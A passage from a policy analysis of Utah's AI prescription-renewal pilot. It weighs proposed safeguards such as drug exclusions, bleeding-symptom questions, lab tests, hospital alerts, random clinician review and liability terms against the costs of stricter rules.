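Flecainide, for example, steadies some irregular heart rhythms but can provoke a fatal one after a heart attack has damaged the patient's heart. That patient's fill record might still show years of punctual refills at the same dose. Removing the drug from the list prevents the AI from renewing it on the strength of that record, but the patient still needs a clinician who knows about the heart attack.

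The proposals for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, act on several terms. The AI would ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. A yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. The questions should lower the chance of a miss, because a patient may have noticed black stools without knowing that they can be a sign of a bleeding ulcer. The 30-day first supply shortens the delay for new users of the service.

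The protection is weaker later in treatment. Someone who starts taking ibuprofen five days into a 90-day supply won't be asked about painkillers for another 85 days. The reviews also return much of the AI's work to physicians, since with 90-day supplies and a review every six months, about every second renewal would fall due around the time of a review.

Required laboratory results help most with changes that patients can't feel. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can lower potassium and sodium to dangerous levels with few early symptoms. The memorandum proposes a test near the start of treatment and another at day 90 but sets no schedule after that. A patient whose potassium falls in the second year would depend on a doctor outside the pilot to order a test.

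A Canadian court case described by the Canadian Cardiovascular Society shows why a patient's apparent reliability is a poor substitute for a test. A truck driver with epilepsy killed a cyclist in a collision, and the court found his doctors partly liable because they had not reported his seizures or run routine blood tests to confirm that he was taking his medication and it was working. The court rejected the defence that he seemed like a normal, compliant patient. An appeal court later cut the doctors' share of the blame from 40 to 5 percent because the driver had skipped medication, concealed seizures and lied on his licence renewal form.

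The memorandum only proposed these safeguards, and the state has clearly adopted only one of them, the removal of flecainide. Under the agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and Doctronic, the office's director can amend the pilot's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The office's published FAQ confirms that it has removed flecainide. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists "Clarification of process on certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot. That could refer to the schedules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone, but the slides don't name the drugs or describe the new process.

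### Hospital alerts and random review

A hospital stay is one of the few clear signs that a stable period has ended. If the hospital automatically notified the company, the AI could suspend the patient's eligibility the same day. The alert would lower the transition rate among the patients who remain eligible by excluding people in the dangerous weeks after discharge. It would also stop the AI from renewing a drug that the hospital had just withdrawn. It wouldn't shorten the detection delay for the crisis, because the hospital staff would already know about it.

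Suspension only blocks the next renewal. A patient who collected 90 days of sertraline in March and entered hospital in April could come home to two months of tablets that a psychiatrist has told them to stop taking. Someone would also need to call the patient.

Alerts also need to arrive quickly. In another Canadian case, a man crashed his car ten days after leaving a psychiatric hospital and sued his doctor for failing to report him to the licensing authority. The court dismissed the claim because a report would probably not have made a difference in time. According to expert testimony, it took an average of 88 days after a doctor's report to confirm that the authority had received it. An alert that slow would nearly always reach an AI company after the patient's next request, even if each supply lasted 90 days.

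Random human review has a different weakness. It would not count as meaningful review under a draft law on clinical AI that Utah's AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published on 24 November 2026. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, the draft counts review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. That excludes checking a sample or checking afterwards, so the monthly audits in the last phase of both refill pilots would not qualify. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Doctronic has.

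The definition seems right if the purpose of review is to protect each patient. Sampling can still show how often the system fails, provided that reviewers contact patients instead of rereading their files. In the 90-day example above, about 575 of the 10,000 patients would be in an undetected transition at any moment. If clinicians phoned 2,000 patients a year at random points in their supply, they would reach about 115 who were in an undetected transition. If the clinicians recognised 80 percent of these cases, they would find 92, fewer than 5 percent of the year's transitions. This would protect few patients directly, but the company would learn far more from finding 92 ill patients whom the AI had cleared than from a high agreement rate.

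Liability affects whether a company acts on such a finding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's posted terms of service capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and denied liability for malpractice. If a company owed so little for a missed bleed but had to pay a clinician for every needless escalation, it would have a financial reason to escalate less. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. The office still proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and the state's slides list updated terms among the pilot's changes. The November draft goes further. It would treat anyone who controls such a system as a health care provider and let a patient recover full damages from any one of them.

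### Returning to a clinician

Patients can also shorten the delay if they can reach a clinician easily. Some hospitals offer patient-initiated follow-up to people with stable rheumatoid arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease. These patients give up routine appointments and ask to be seen when their symptoms return. Like a stability rule, this arrangement reduces supervision for stable patients, but it also lets them return to a clinician's care quickly.

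This arrangement suits these diseases because a flare-up is usually hard to miss. A person with swollen joints or bloody diarrhoea knows something is wrong and wants help. It works less well for damage that builds up without symptoms, so patients on some of the stronger drugs still need regular blood tests.

The refill pilots have part of this, since a request can lead to a clinician. But a patient who gets worse in week four of a 90-day supply has no open request and must decide to come back. If half of the patients in transition contacted a clinician within a week, the average delay in the 90-day example would fall from 105 days to 56, a larger improvement than most companies could expect from better questions.

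That average would hide a large difference between patients. People whose illness leaves their judgment intact would get help within days, while the rest would wait as long as before. A man in early mania sees no reason to call. Someone with psychosis may distrust the clinic, and a severely depressed person may believe that nothing can help. As returning becomes easier for most patients, more of the remaining harm will fall on those who can't recognise that they need to return.

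One remedy is for patients, while they are well, to name a relative or friend who may contact the clinic, and to agree on the signs that should prompt a call. Relatives often notice changes before a psychotic relapse, so they could sometimes act before the next refill request. This won't help people who live alone, and some patients will have good reasons not to want their family involved. A service could give these patients shorter supplies or regular calls from a nurse, although they may feel punished for being alone.

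### What strictness costs

Every measure that sends more patients to clinicians depends on clinicians being available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites national estimates that between 9.7 and about 25 percent of adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A mandatory visit at day 90 could therefore cut off the apixaban supply of a patient who intends to comply. The free video appointments that the memorandum suggests for patients without records would help, but blood tests would still have to be done in person.

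The memorandum's figure of 125,000 deaths a year from missed medication is little help in deciding how strict a rule should be. The estimate is at least 12 years old, since it comes from a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire on adherence and health care costs. The memorandum also describes the deaths only as "associated with" missed medication, and people who miss doses may be sicker or poorer to begin with.

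Relapse data give a better idea of the scale for antidepressants. In the ANTLER trial, patients who stopped taking them relapsed at about twice the rate of those who continued. If that difference applied from the first day of a gap, 1,000 patients who each went two weeks without tablets would have about 20 extra relapses. The true number could be lower, because the effect of stopping may take time to appear, or higher, because most of ANTLER's patients tapered their dose instead of stopping abruptly. A safeguard that caused these gaps would have to prevent at least a comparable amount of harm to be worthwhile.

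Strictness also uses up the time that automation was meant to save. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its comparison of the two pilots that AI renewals free clinicians for more complex, higher-risk patients. If 10,000 people on blood thinners each had two 20-minute reviews a year, as the memorandum's schedule implies, the reviews would take about 6,700 hours, the work of three to four full-time clinicians. Some of that time would help patients with more than the prescription. Michelle Mello, quoted in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, worries that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals will lose an important opportunity for preventive care.

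Escalation can leave a patient without tablets while they wait for a clinician, which accounts for much of its harm. A service could give most escalated patients a week or two of tablets to cover the wait. Another week of sertraline is usually safer than an abrupt stop for a patient who reports sleeping badly, but another week of a blood thinner could kill a patient with black stools, who needs urgent care the same day. The service would therefore need to give the AI separate instructions for each drug and warning sign, and have enough clinicians on duty to respond before the short supply ran out.
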